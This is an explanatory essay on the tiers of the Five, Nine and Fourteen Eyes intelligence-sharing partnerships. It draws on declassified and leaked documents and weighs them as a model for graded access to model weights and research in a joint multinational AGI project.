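# Intelligence-sharing circles, from the Five Eyes to wider partnerships, as a model for tiered access in a joint AGI project

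## What are the Five, Nine and Fourteen Eyes, and why compare an AGI project with them?

The Five Eyes is a partnership in which the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence, especially from intercepted communications. Wider groups of partners around these five states receive less. The best documented of these groups, the Fourteen Eyes, has fourteen members. The Nine Eyes is a disputed label that appears in leaked documents for a sharing group of nine states, and writers disagree about which states belong to it.

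States grade access this way because they gain from pooling secrets but do not trust every partner equally. Governments building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together would be in much the same position, so the intelligence partnerships are worth studying as a possible model.

### Signals intelligence, raw and finished

Signals intelligence (SIGINT) is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for it. *Signals Intelligence*, an NSA page for the general public, lists foreign communications systems, radars and weapons systems among the agency's sources. SIGINT can therefore come from a telephone call between two ministers or the pulse of an air-defence radar.

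An intelligence agency intercepts a signal and makes it usable, for instance by decrypting or translating it. Analysts then look for what matters in it, and the agency writes a report for readers elsewhere in government. Raw intelligence is the material before analysis, and finished intelligence is the report. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, defines raw signals intelligence in its *Procedures for the Availability or Dissemination of Raw Signals Intelligence Information*. Intercept counts as raw if nobody has yet evaluated it for foreign intelligence purposes, or if nobody has "minimized" it, meaning that nobody has gone through it to delete or mask details about Americans that the rules do not allow the agency to keep and pass on.

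Raw intelligence is worth more to a partner than a finished report, but sharing it is riskier for the supplier. Suppose an agency records ten thousand calls passing through one telephone exchange and writes a single report saying that a certain general will move a brigade on Tuesday. A partner who receives only the report learns about the brigade, while one who receives the recordings can also check the translation, search for other names, and find a call the agency thought too dull to mention. That partner can probably also work out which exchange the agency has tapped, and will end up holding the private conversations of many strangers.

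The US restricts access to raw intercept even among its own agencies. Under the ODNI procedures, an agency that wants it from the NSA must send a written request at a senior level, explaining what the material is for, why other sources will not do, roughly how many analysts will see it and for how long. The NSA official who reviews the request must consider whether narrower access, or something other than raw material, would meet the need. If the NSA agrees, the two agencies sign a memorandum that lasts at most three years. These procedures cover only sharing within the US government, and sharing with foreign partners is a further step.

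### The core and the partners outside it

The Five Eyes are the core of the system. Their signals-intelligence agencies are the NSA, Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Canada's Communications Security Establishment, the Australian Signals Directorate and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau. The name began as shorthand for a stamp that restricted documents to Australian, Canadian, New Zealand, British and American eyes. The formal basis is an agreement that Britain and the United States signed on 5 March 1946, according to the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*, the web page where the agency published the early texts.

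The NSA calls each of its four core partners a Second Party. According to the *NSA Glossary*, an independent compilation last updated in May 2026, each of the five agencies regards itself as the First Party and the other four as Second Parties, so the NSA is a Second Party to Australia's agency. The American usage has stuck because most of the surviving documents are American.

Only the United States and Britain signed the 1946 agreement, but they chose to include Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the core of the partnership. The three countries received "special consideration" so as "to not consider them as Third Parties", according to a 1985 NSA review quoted in *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019). Scarlet Kim and Paulina Perlin came from two organisations that sued the US government for its records on the partnership. No sixth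 country has since been given the same status.

A Third Party is a state outside the Five Eyes whose agency has a formal bilateral signals-intelligence agreement with the NSA. The Atlantic Council's *How the NSA Targets Germany and Europe*, a reprint of an article from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, puts the number of Third Parties at around 30. According to the *NSA Glossary*, a number of states outside the five have made agreements covering both raw data and finished reports, so it is wrong to say, as some accounts do, that only Second Parties receive raw intelligence. The difference is that the Five Eyes share with each other by default and list their exceptions, while a Third Party gets whatever it has negotiated.

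The other difference is that Second Parties have a protection from NSA spying that Third Parties lack. The *Der Spiegel* reporters quote an internal NSA presentation: "We can, and often do, target the signals of most 3rd party foreign partners." The American court authorisation behind some of this collection fits this difference. Statewatch's *Court gave NSA broad leeway in surveillance, documents show*, a short notice from a civil-liberties group, relays newspaper reports that the NSA had permission to intercept information "concerning" all but four countries: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An authorisation sets out what an agency may do, so this one does not prove that the NSA was listening to all 193 governments on the list. The presentation is stronger evidence because in it the NSA described its own practice to its own staff.

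Nine of the Third Parties meet with the core in a group formally called SIGINT Seniors Europe, also known as the Fourteen Eyes. The Intercept's *The Powerful Global Spy Alliance You Never Knew Existed* (2018) lists its members as of April 2013 as the five core states plus Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The members are not equals, since the five belong to a closer partnership that the other nine cannot see into. The nine are not at the bottom either, because some twenty other Third Parties are outside the group altogether, if the figure of around 30 is right. Any group of partners that receives less than the core is an outer circle, and a state can be in one outer circle and not in another.

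### How good the evidence is

Almost everything the public knows about the outer circles comes from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who gave journalists a large collection of the agency's internal documents in 2013, so much of the detail is more than a decade old. The list of fourteen members was correct, as far as anyone can tell, in the spring of 2013. When The Intercept published it five years later, it said only that the group "likely remains active", and the NSA and GCHQ declined to answer its questions. Some of the documents are articles from *SIDToday*, an internal newsletter. Because NSA staff wrote them for one another, the articles are frank about what Americans thought of the partners, but they include very little about the partners' own views of the Americans.

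The core is better documented, because governments have officially released some of its papers. The NSA and GCHQ published early versions of their agreement in 2010. In 2017, Privacy International, a British campaigning organisation, and a clinic at Yale Law School sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people request government records, and obtained NSA documents that run up to November 2016. Kim and Perlin report that these contain long redactions and that the government could not locate most of the supplementary memoranda on which the partnership runs day to day. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to reconstruct the whole arrangement. Kim and Perlin were on the suing side and had an interest in stressing what remains hidden, but that does not affect the passages they quote from the released papers.

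The leaked and declassified papers agree on the basic structure (who is a Second Party, who is a Third, and what follows from that status), so that part is reliable. There is far less evidence about present membership, the volume of sharing, and what has changed since Snowden.

Companies that sell virtual private networks (VPNs), services that route a customer's internet traffic through another computer to hide it from the local network, have written a great deal about the "Eyes", but their accounts are unreliable and best avoided as sources. These companies profit when customers worry about surveillance. They typically present the Five, Nine and Fourteen Eyes as three neat treaties and warn that a firm based in any member state must give its customers' data to all the others. The Intercept's reporters found something looser, a coalition of eavesdropping agencies that holds an annual conference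 and exchanges intercepts.

### What a joint AGI project would have to share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A joint AGI project would be a programme run by several states to build it. So far it is only a proposal. States might want such a project because the computers and electricity cost more than most of them can afford alone, specialists are few, and governments may prefer a shared programme to a race. The members would contribute unequally. One might bring most of the chips, another might bring cheap power or a strong research community, and several might offer little besides money and political support.

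The project would then own three things that members might want. The most valuable are the model weights, the numbers that make up an AI model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. The weights are a large file, and nobody can recall a copy once someone else has it. Whoever holds a copy can run the model for any purpose on suitable computers and can train it further, including in ways that remove restrictions its makers built in.

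Hosted access is the alternative to holding the model file. The model runs on its owner's computers, and users send it questions or tasks and receive the results. Most people already use commercial AI systems this way. Hosted access is cheaper and more convenient for users than holding the file, but the owner can record their requests, refuse some of them, and end access at any time.

Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train or run a model better. For example, a researcher might discover that presenting the training data in a different order halves the computing bill. This insight can spread without any file crossing a border, because she can remember it and explain it to colleagues back home. A state with the insight and enough chips could build a comparable model itself.

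A project with a single owner can leave these matters to the owner. With several owners, someone has to decide who gets which of the three, and both sharing the weights and withholding them carry risks. If every member holds the weights, they are only as safe as the worst-guarded copy, and each new member gives foreign spies another place to try to steal them. A member could also leave with its copy, or turn the model against another member. But a government that has paid for the system and can use it only through someone else's computers cannot easily check whether the model is safe or what the others are doing with it, and it may lose access during a quarrel. Its parliament will also want to know what the money bought. Companies and governments already limit who may use the strongest models, so the problem is not purely hypothetical.

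Other joint ventures are less useful as models for tiered access. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, is the familiar example of states sharing the cost of a machine that none of them would build alone, but it publishes its results, so it has never had to decide which members can see them. The Five Eyes and their partners have been making such decisions about secrets for eighty years.

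Some of the mechanics of sharing are also similar. Under the ODNI procedures, the NSA can give another American agency access to raw intercept by letting that agency's analysts work on NSA systems, placing the data in a shared government cloud, or transferring a copy to the agency's own computers. An AGI project choosing between hosted access and a transfer of weights faces roughly the same options. The comparison is loose, because an intercept about troop movements can lose most of its value within days, while model weights remain usable. Sharing AI also gives a partner new capabilities rather than just information. How much these differences matter is not obvious in advance.

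The main question in the comparison is therefore whether the members of a joint AGI project can grade access by trust without losing the partners who get less. The answer depends technically on whether limits on access can hold when they protect a file that anyone can copy or an idea that anyone can remember, and politically on whether a state that could use its money, chips and researchers elsewhere would accept a place in an outer circle and stay there.

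## What do the five core members share, and what do they withhold from each other?

The core members' rule of sharing by default and listing the exceptions began as an agreement between the United States and Britain. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined on weaker terms, and the United States withholds some information even from Britain.

### The bargain of 1946

British and American negotiators settled the terms of their agreement four months before the signing in March 1946. The draft survives as *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), from the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (ANCIB), which represented the American side. Its British counterpart was the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB). The two sides revised the agreement a decade later, and the papers of that revision (LSIB, 1955) include a complete redraft from October 1956. Kim and Perlin describe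 the main texts of the 1946 original and the later version as nearly identical, so the draft and redraft together are a dependable guide to what the two governments signed.

The agreement covered communications intelligence, the part of SIGINT that comes from messages rather than from, say, radar pulses. The two boards agreed to exchange the products of six kinds of work on foreign communications:

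- collecting traffic, meaning the intercepted messages themselves
- acquiring documents and equipment, such as a codebook or a cipher machine
- traffic analysis, the study of who transmits to whom, when and how often, which analysts can do even when they cannot read the messages
- cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes and ciphers
- decryption and translation
- finding out how foreigners organise their communications and what procedures and equipment they use

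Britain and the United States exchanged these products, including intercepts, by default. To withhold one, either side had to make a case for an exclusion and get the other's agreement, and both promised to hold exclusions to "the absolute minimum".

The two sides had more freedom to withhold methods and techniques, such as how their analysts had broken a particular cipher. Either could do so without the other's consent when its "special interests" required it. It only had to notify the other side and describe what it was withholding, in enough detail (by its own judgement) to convey the significance. An agency could therefore conceal how it had read a message more easily than it could conceal the message's contents. Partners in an AGI project might want a similar distinction, since a laboratory may be more willing to share a model's answers than to explain how to train the model.

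By 1956 the negotiators had specified that each side would send the other all its raw traffic, finished reports and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request", along with information about its priorities and its present and planned facilities. Each country posted a senior liaison officer to the other. Liaison officers normally had free access to the sections that produced intelligence, except any that held material outside the exchange.

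The clause on third parties, which then meant anyone outside the United States and the British Commonwealth, gave each side a veto over the other's dealings with them. Under the 1945 draft, neither side could tell a third party that the agreement existed, or work with one until the other side agreed that it was advisable. The side concerned could then proceed in its own way without disclosing its exact channels, but it had to share the results. The 1956 negotiators relaxed only the secrecy, letting either side reveal the agreement if the other consented. A 1985 NSA review, which Kim and Perlin quote, describes the same arrangement. The NSA and GCHQ still sought each other's agreement before entering a third-party relationship, and both still received the results.

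In 1961 the two governments made a similar promise about classified information in general. According to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), each agreed not to release the other's secrets to a third government without approval, and to use them only for the purpose for which it had received them.

Under the remaining clauses of the 1946 agreement, neither board could deal with the other country's agencies without the other board's knowledge. Both had to follow common security rules, and neither could give intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially without the other's consent. Either side could end the agreement at any time by giving notice. Under these terms, a partner who left would face no penalty beyond losing the exchange, and the prospect of that loss has evidently kept both governments in for eighty years.

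### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

In 1945 Canada, Australia and New Zealand were Dominions, self-governing members of the British Commonwealth. Kim and Perlin trace their special status to Appendix J of the revised agreement, but the negotiators had already written in November 1945 that the Dominions, though not parties to the agreement, would not count as third parties. Appendix J repeated this, named the countries it covered and set conditions.

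The two boards recognised only Canada, Australia and New Zealand as collaborating Commonwealth countries. India, Pakistan and South Africa also belonged to the Commonwealth, so they were not third parties, but the agreement gave them nothing. Britain could not begin work on communications intelligence with any of these three without first asking the Americans for their views.

Before the three could collaborate, they had to give the London board formal assurances that they would keep to the clauses on third parties, dissemination and commercial use, and accept its handling rules without reservation. If they broke those rules, Britain could stop working with them.

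Canada had more independence than Australia or New Zealand. The Americans had to obtain London's views before completing an arrangement with a Canadian agency, but they did not need its permission. They could make arrangements with Australia and New Zealand only through London or with its prior approval. Similarly, either board could approve passing intelligence to a Canadian, but only the London board could approve passing it to an Australian or a New Zealander.

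Neither Australia nor New Zealand had a fully national agency. Under an annexure to Appendix J, the Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation with a mixed staff. It came under the Australian defence department, but GCHQ controlled its technical work. GCHQ also told the NSA what tasks Melbourne had and notified it before Melbourne took on a new one.

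American officials accepted this hierarchy. In its *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), the United States Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), by then the American party to the agreement, discussed posting a senior liaison officer to Melbourne. He would do the same job as his colleague in London but would not be accredited to any Australian or New Zealand board. The Americans regarded the London board as the authority on policy for both countries.

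The British held the same view. Their April 1955 proposal, which the Americans circulated under the same title as USCIB's *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), included a procedure for informing the countries affected. The British suggested inviting these countries to consider only the annexure, and telling them what the main appendix contained. The NSA has blacked out the names, but the annexure dealt with Australia and New Zealand, so they are almost certainly the countries.

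The three also received less, because the boards agreed to send them only the technical material that the director of GCHQ or the NSA judged relevant to their agencies' tasks. Neither board could pass on an item from the other without the other's consent. On shared tasks, which the NSA selected, Melbourne and the NSA would exchange everything, except that each could withhold material "at its discretion" in special circumstances. GCHQ and the NSA had no such discretion to withhold products from each other.

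Sharing everything by default since the 1940s therefore describes the Anglo-American relationship, although some writers attribute it to all five members. Later rules are more equal. Kim and Perlin report that under a 2012 NSA directive all four partners receive American raw traffic, technical material and finished reports on "mutual targets". The agencies still have to agree which targets are mutual, and they record the degree of collaboration on each in separate memoranda.

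Accounts differ about when Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) gives 1948 for Canada and 1956 for Australia and New Zealand. AP's report on the same release, *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, says they signed on "in later years". The papers do not fit a simple date of entry. All three had worked with the Americans during the war, according to the NSA's release page. The 1945 draft exempted them from third-party status, and by 1955 Britain already had arrangements with each of them.

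The British memorandum of April 1955 traces the new Appendix J to a three-party conference in Melbourne in September 1953, whose results the Americans ratified that December. The two boards probably finished writing Australia and New Zealand into their documents in 1956. The process continued after that, since the NSA has also released a version of the annexure dated February 1961.

This history suggests that the founders of a joint AGI project can promise a privileged status before they decide what it includes. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were insiders in 1945, but the British and Americans took another decade to settle what the three countries would get.

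### What the Americans keep from the other four

The NSA uses the phrase "U.S. ONLY" for material outside the exchange. The phrase appears in a background paper that the agency wrote for President Clinton in May 1997, shortly before he was to meet the British prime minister, Tony Blair. According to Kim and Perlin, the paper described the exchange with Britain as unrestricted except for areas that either party had asked to exclude, such as U.S. ONLY information. The NSA has blacked out the next passage, so the public does not know what else the paper listed.

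A few exclusions are known. Under an NSA policy revised in 2016, the four partners may not see American-only keying material (the secret values that set up encryption equipment) or the material that protects communications for nuclear command and control. The NSA also filters its databases by the markings on the data, so partner staff see only what it has cleared for their country.

NSA managers have found it hard to say exactly what they share. In 1993 and 1994, congressional staff, the Defense Department and the General Accounting Office, which audited government for Congress, were reviewing the agency's foreign relationships. In a November 1993 memorandum, the NSA's Operations Directorate reported that no single document described the exchange with Britain in enough detail, and that listing everything the agency shared would take too many staff hours. The directorate proposed listing instead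 what the NSA did not exchange, then what it might have to withhold within the next five to eight years, and what new things it should share.

This is good evidence that sharing was the default, because the managers wrote it for internal use and were complaining about the workload. It also points to a weakness, because an agency that knows only what it withholds cannot easily work out how much a partner already has, or report it to an auditor.

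The Americans sometimes share intelligence with only some of the core members. Four Eyes usually means the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and Three Eyes means the same group without Canada. New Zealand is in neither, which fits its loss of much American intelligence in the 1980s. The labels are best understood as distribution lists for particular documents or operations. They do not appear in the 1945 draft or the revision papers of the 1950s, and a country that the Americans leave off one list remains in the partnership.

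### Who does the work

The five members' agencies divide their work mainly by target, meaning a particular government, armed force or network whose communications they want. They call this "division of effort". Popular accounts often give each member a region instead, with New Zealand, for instance, covering the South Pacific. Geography does matter, since an antenna in one hemisphere can pick up signals that a station in the other cannot.

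In an appendix on cryptanalysis in the LSIB papers, British and American negotiators in the 1950s rejected the allocation of major tasks to one agency alone as "undesirable and impracticable as a main principle". They preferred to exchange proposals for removing duplication and to keep sending each other raw traffic even when they had informally divided the work. If GCHQ took the lead on one country's diplomatic ciphers, the NSA would normally still receive the intercepts and could check the results or take the work back.

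In October 1956 the negotiators also agreed not to "over-formalise" the technical arrangements between the two directors, who would go on settling matters by signal and letter. The confusion of 1993 probably goes back to that choice. The 1985 review, an NSA assessment of its relationship with GCHQ, found many written memoranda between the two agencies, but also a significant amount of work-sharing that had grown out of personal contact and had no formal document behind it. For each target of mutual interest, staff reached an understanding about who would collect, process and report.

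Such arrangements depend on constant contact. The 1985 reviewers described annual conferences of senior managers, frequent visits by analysts, and direct British access to NSA computer systems. They also wanted to improve control over the exchange and propose further contributions from each side, so at least some people at the NSA thought the exchange needed active management.

Dividing the work saves money, but it also makes the partners depend on each other. The 1997 paper for Clinton contains the sentence "Some GCHQ [REDACTED] exist solely to satisfy NSA tasking." Kim and Perlin read this as a sign that the NSA was outsourcing some of its collection to Britain. That is plausible, though the redacted noun could refer to listening stations, teams or individual projects, and the scale is unknown. Whatever the noun was, GCHQ would have been left with idle capacity if the Americans had withdrawn,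 and the NSA would have lost intelligence it had no plans to collect itself.

### Partner staff inside the NSA

An integree is an employee of one partner's agency who works inside another's. Under a 2014 NSA policy, a GCHQ analyst posted to the NSA as an integree is supposed to take orders only from the NSA. A liaison officer, by contrast, openly represents the home agency and argues for its interests.

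The boards had allowed for such postings in the 1956 redraft. The two directors could assign specialists to each other's agencies if they agreed on who would direct them, with the details of that agreement to be worked out case by case.

In an undated assessment of the NSA's relationship with GCHQ, which Kim and Perlin summarise, an NSA liaison officer wrote that the two agencies exchanged large numbers of integrees and complained that parts of GCHQ had begun to use theirs as representatives. Some had become special assistants in offices that handled sensitive missions, where they acted as "lobbyists for GCHQ seniors in policy matters".

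In one of the officer's two examples, a GCHQ official pressed hard to place an integree in a particular NSA post, and the NSA refused because the post would have revealed operations it did not share with Britain. In the other, a well-placed GCHQ employee drafted a memorandum of agreement that committed the NSA to assist GCHQ. The officer argued that the British should not have been writing American promises, but did not argue that the assistance was wrong.

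This is the view of one liaison officer, who had a professional reason to resent integrees who did liaison work. The complaint is still credible because it rests on specific incidents and the officer was writing to improve the relationship. The assessment ends with questions the NSA apparently had not answered, including whether to set a policy on integrees and who should decide how many electronic links the two agencies had.

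Integrees make the core different from a distribution list. Markings can keep documents from a British integree, but not knowledge of how the office works, which projects have money and whom to ask. An AGI laboratory with seconded researchers from several states would have the same problem, and it would be more serious because much of what a member might want to withhold would be know-how that the researchers picked up in their daily work.

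### Do the five spy on each other?

Officials and journalists commonly assume that the five do not spy on one another. AP described the 1946 agreement as, in part, a secret deal between the United States and Britain not to do so. Neither the 1945 draft nor the 1956 redraft contains such a promise in the text the NSA has released. The closest provision is an agreement to exchange intelligence on "foreign" communications, with a foreign country defined as any country other than the United States and the members of the Commonwealth.

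That definition excludes messages between, say, Canadian ministers from the exchange, but it does not forbid anyone to intercept them. The NSA has blacked out part of the definition of foreign communications, and some appendices remain secret, so an explicit promise may exist. On the published evidence, though, the expectation is a custom that grew up around the agreement.

The court authorisation that left out only the four Second Parties suggests that the custom has some force, but the NSA did not treat it as absolute. A draft directive of 2005, which Snowden leaked, acknowledged a common understanding that the American and British governments would not target each other's citizens, but added that each had reserved the right to do so when its national interest required. It also set out how NSA staff could seek internal approval to target people in a Second Party country without telling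 that country's agency, or after the agency had refused to cooperate. Nothing public shows whether the NSA adopted the draft or ever used the procedure.

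## How do the wider groups of partners work?

The custom that restrains the five from spying on one another does not extend to the Third Parties, the partners outside the core. Some Third Parties also belong to groups that the NSA leads for a particular region or war. The Fourteen Eyes is one such group, and the Nine Eyes was very probably another.

### What Third Party status involves

In 2013 the NSA had agreements with 33 Third Parties, according to an agency presentation that The Intercept (2014) reported. Electrospaces, a weblog that collects and interprets leaked documents on signals intelligence, lists them. They include most of Western Europe, along with Japan, Israel, Algeria, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Norway and Pakistan had the same formal status, so the status alone is a poor guide to how far the Americans trust a partner.

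A foreign agency can help the NSA without this status. For a short-term need, the NSA can work through the CIA's chief of station in that country, an official said in NSA's *Third Party Relationships* (2014), an interview from the internal newsletter. The NSA sets up a formal relationship when the exchange grows in volume or complexity, or when the two sides must pass warnings to each other quickly. The Director of National Intelligence has to approve it.

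The two agencies then settle specific points in memorandums of understanding, so the scope of cooperation differs between countries and changes over time. Sixteen Third Parties, including Ethiopia and Taiwan, contributed to a worldwide network of antennas for locating radio transmitters. Some partners gave the NSA access to international cables. An older article on Electrospaces treats the exchange of raw data as the main difference between Third Parties and looser partners.

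Liaison officers handle the daily contact. The NSA's liaison office in Germany had 18 staff in 2012, and the agency planned to cut that number to six the following year. Third Parties may also keep officers at NSA headquarters. The older Electrospaces article describes both sides posting them, but the weblog's more recent survey leaves the question open.

Two NSA offices reported in *Up For Consideration* (2006) that the agency had never placed Third Party employees, or "integrees", in its own workspaces, at headquarters or in the field. They credited the exchange of staff with much of the success of the Five Eyes. By then the NSA was willing to consider Third Party integrees, but only case by case.

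Some Third Parties spy on the Americans in return. According to NSA's *SIGINT Relationship Between the US and Israel*, the Israelis are "extraordinarily good" partners who also target the United States to learn its positions on the Middle East, and France collects technical intelligence on the US Defense Department. Partners evidently tolerate being spied on as long as nobody confirms it. According to NSA (2014) guidelines on classifying its records from 1945 to 1967, Third Parties may suspect they were targets in those years, but would probably cooperate less if it became a known fact. The guidelines add that Third Parties often supply information about one another.

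### The European group

SIGINT Seniors Europe began in 1982 with nine members, who shared information on the Soviet armed forces. The "seniors" are the heads of the signals-intelligence agencies, who meet once a year. The NSA director chairs the group, an executive board runs it day to day, and subgroups cover topics such as terrorism and analytic tools, according to NSA's *SIGINT Partnership Agrees to Greater Sharing* (2010).

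Members exchange material through a shared database, SIGDASYS. According to Electrospaces, which draws on a 2001 study of Dutch signals intelligence for the early history, SIGDASYS started as a backup in case one country lost its own interception capacity. Members later added military intercepts and other information, and each could take out what it needed in return for what it had contributed. This reduced duplicated collection, and the system played an important part in the Gulf War of 1990–91.

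The annual meetings did not always impress the Americans. One senior NSA official called the partnership a "waste of good food", a remark that the agency's foreign affairs staff recalled in *SIGINT Seniors Making History* (2005) because they thought it no longer applied. The members formed a counterterrorism coalition in December 2001 and provided round-the-clock threat warnings for the 2004 Athens Olympics. By 2005 they were also sharing metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Because metadata was more sensitive, the agency heads asked their counterterrorism deputies to write down each country's legal and policy limits.

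The group's decisions do not bind its members' agencies. At the 2010 conference in Berlin, the agency heads agreed in principle to share more about Afghanistan, terrorism, piracy and the defence of computer networks. The NSA official who reported this reminded colleagues that such decisions did not automatically become NSA policy, even though the NSA's director had chaired the conference.

Some members have also resisted closer integration. In 2013 the NSA wanted a permanent building where analysts from all the countries could work together. The Intercept reports that GCHQ supported the plan but some unnamed members kept objecting. The NSA preferred a site in Britain because that would give it the most freedom to run the operation for the Five Eyes' benefit.

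By 2010 the fourteen were the core plus nine European states, which is how writers often describe the group. In 2005 it had only twelve members, including Belgium and Spain but not Australia or New Zealand, which both belong to the core.

### The Pacific group

SIGINT Seniors Pacific followed in 2005. The five core members founded it with Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. The agency heads first met in Hawaii that May, according to NSA's *SIGINT Seniors Pacific* (2005). The NSA hosted the meeting and had sent the others its draft of the group's operating plan for comment six weeks earlier. Its director was again the chair. The members agreed to start with counterterrorism and consider other subjects later.

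The Pacific group's output was modest at first. Its members issued 70 intelligence reports in a year, half of them from the NSA, according to NSA's *SIGINT Seniors Pacific Successes Highlighted at Conference* (2007). They also listed the Asian languages in which each could help the others. The NSA built a secure network, CRUSHED ICE, to connect the members' headquarters. In June 2007 the NSA's Hawaii office used the network for the first exchange of a voice recording among all members, as its staff reported in NSA's *Linguistic Resource Sharing in Asia-Pacific Takes Step Forward* (2007).

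The heads of the agencies admit new members only by consensus. France and India had joined by 2013, bringing the group to ten. Japan had turned down an invitation when the group began because it feared exposure, but it kept working directly with the United States. By March 2007 the two countries were exchanging summaries from their reconnaissance flights over East Asia, according to NSA's *US, Japan Now Exchanging Collection from Reconnaissance Missions* (2007).

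### The Afghanistan coalition

In Afghanistan the NSA graded its partners openly and for a single purpose. It lacked translators and had little or no coverage of mobile phones in some parts of the country. From 2007 several European armies there began using devices that imitate a phone mast to intercept traffic from nearby phones. The NSA wanted this data for the Real Time Regional Gateway (RT-RG), a system at Bagram airfield that stored and analysed intercepts close to the fighting. Commanders used the system to find, capture and kill insurgents.

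The Intercept's *Mission Creep* (2019) draws on an NSA briefing of June 2009 that sorted the partners into four levels:

- **Five Eyes:** the core had full access to signals intelligence and integrated its operations completely.
- **Nine Eyes:** Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway joined the five in the Afghanistan SIGINT Coalition, with access to RT-RG data, immediate threat warnings and better information for locating targets.
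- **14 Eyes:** Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden could use CENTER ICE, a secure network for messages and warnings, and received some of the same benefits with delays and limits.
- **41 Eyes:** the remaining states in the NATO-led force received standard NATO intelligence.

To enter the second level, a state had to share its intercepted phone data in real time or close to it. But sharing data was not the only test. France was in the coalition by mid-2009, although it was not yet feeding its data into RT-RG. Poland never became a member, even though its troops collected some 71 million phone records in one month, more than the 62 million the French collected in a comparable period. Electrospaces' *From 9-Eyes to 14-Eyes* (2019) infers that the coalition was open only to states already in SIGINT Seniors Europe. This inference fits the membership better than the article's other claim,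 that partners got back as much as they put in.

Sweden and Germany joined the coalition in 2010, and Belgium, Italy and Spain had joined by January 2013, giving it the same fourteen members as SIGINT Seniors Europe. Analysts from several member states worked side by side at a new centre in Bagram. An NSA manager marvelled that a French linguist could use American intercepts to support Polish troops. The NSA had never placed Third Party staff in its own workspaces as of mid-2006, so its practice had evidently changed during the war.

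### What was the Nine Eyes?

On 2 November 2013 the Guardian reported that the Nine Eyes consisted of the Five Eyes plus Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It did not say when the group was formed or what it was for. Some journalists took the name to be a general ranking of partners. For example, The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark is one of the NSA’s ‘9-Eyes’* (2013) described Denmark as having reached the second-highest level of intelligence-sharing with the Americans.

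Three actual groups of nine states could lie behind the label.

| Group | Date | Members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian's Nine Eyes | Published 2013 | Five Eyes, Denmark, France, Netherlands, Norway | Not stated |
| Founders of SIGINT Seniors Europe | 1982 | Names not known | Soviet military |
| NATO section of a military test network | From 2006 | United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Spain | Trials of command and reconnaissance systems |
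| Afghanistan SIGINT Coalition | 2009 | Five Eyes, Denmark, France, Netherlands, Norway | Phone data for the war |

The countries on the Guardian's list are unlikely to be the founders of SIGINT Seniors Europe. The list includes Australia and New Zealand, which were outside the group in 2005, so both would have had to help found it, leave and later rejoin.

Members of the test network, the Combined Federated Battle Laboratories Network, were marking information for release to "9-Eyes" by 2008, as Electrospaces' *Five Eyes, 9-Eyes and many more* (2013) showed. But the network's 9-Eyes section was for NATO members, which rules out Australia and New Zealand, and it left out Denmark.

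The Afghanistan coalition has the same nine members as the group the NSA's briefing calls the Nine Eyes. The Guardian listed the groups in the same order, with five, nine, 14 and 41 members, and described the group of 41 as the allied coalition in Afghanistan. Its reporters had also read in GCHQ documents that Germany was "a little grumpy" at not being invited into the Nine Eyes, which makes sense for a state that joined the coalition in 2010.

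The documents therefore best support reading the Guardian's Nine Eyes as the first members of the Afghanistan coalition. In the same years, the test network used the label for a different group of nine. Electrospaces argued in 2013 that only one such group could exist at a time, because a marking on a secret document must be unambiguous, but dropped that view once the 2009 briefing became public. A separate Nine Eyes that shared intelligence on every subject is still possible, but none of these documents describes one.

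The coalition is now partly public. Since 2022 the NSA has acknowledged on its website that up to 14 nations combined their signals intelligence to support troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, though the passage that Electrospaces quotes does not name them.

### Four levels for computer network operations

The NSA ranked countries differently for computer network operations, which include breaking into foreign networks and defending one's own. An archive of the Snowden papers dates the leaked page, NSA's *Sharing Computer Network Operations Cryptologic Information With Foreign Partners*, to January 2009. Electrospaces describes four levels. The NSA offered "comprehensive cooperation" (Tier A) to the other four core members and "focused cooperation" (Tier B) to 19 countries, most of them European. "Limited cooperation" was for states such as France, Israel, India and Pakistan, and "exceptional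 cooperation" was for countries the US considered hostile to its interests.

Tier B and the Third Parties were overlapping but different groups of countries, though Tier B is often mistaken for the list of Third Parties. According to Electrospaces, Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received Snowden's documents, made this mistake in his 2014 book *No Place to Hide*. Iceland, Luxembourg and Switzerland were in Tier B but were not Third Parties, while 17 of the 33 Third Parties, including France, Israel and Finland, were not in Tier B. The two lists may be about four years apart, so a few states could have changed status in between, but that is unlikely to explain so many differences.

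A state's rank depended on the subject, and France is the clearest example. In 2009 it was in the second of four levels for phone data in Afghanistan and in the third for computer network operations.

### The 2020 group with Japan, France and South Korea

Electrospaces reports that the Five Eyes formed a group with Japan, France and South Korea in January 2020. Its subjects included North Korea and China's military, cyber and space activities. The three outsiders would get better access than before, but less than a core member. The evidence is thinner than for the earlier groups, because nobody has published an internal NSA paper about this one comparable to the briefings on Afghanistan. The report is still plausible, because Japan and South Korea are obvious partners on North Korea, and French military intelligence officials had reportedly been attending meetings with the Five Eyes in Washington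 since 2017.

The Electrospaces survey, updated in January 2025, lists no later enlargement of this group. That is only weak evidence that none took place, since the Nine Eyes existed for four years before outsiders heard of it.

### Rings, or a hub with spokes?

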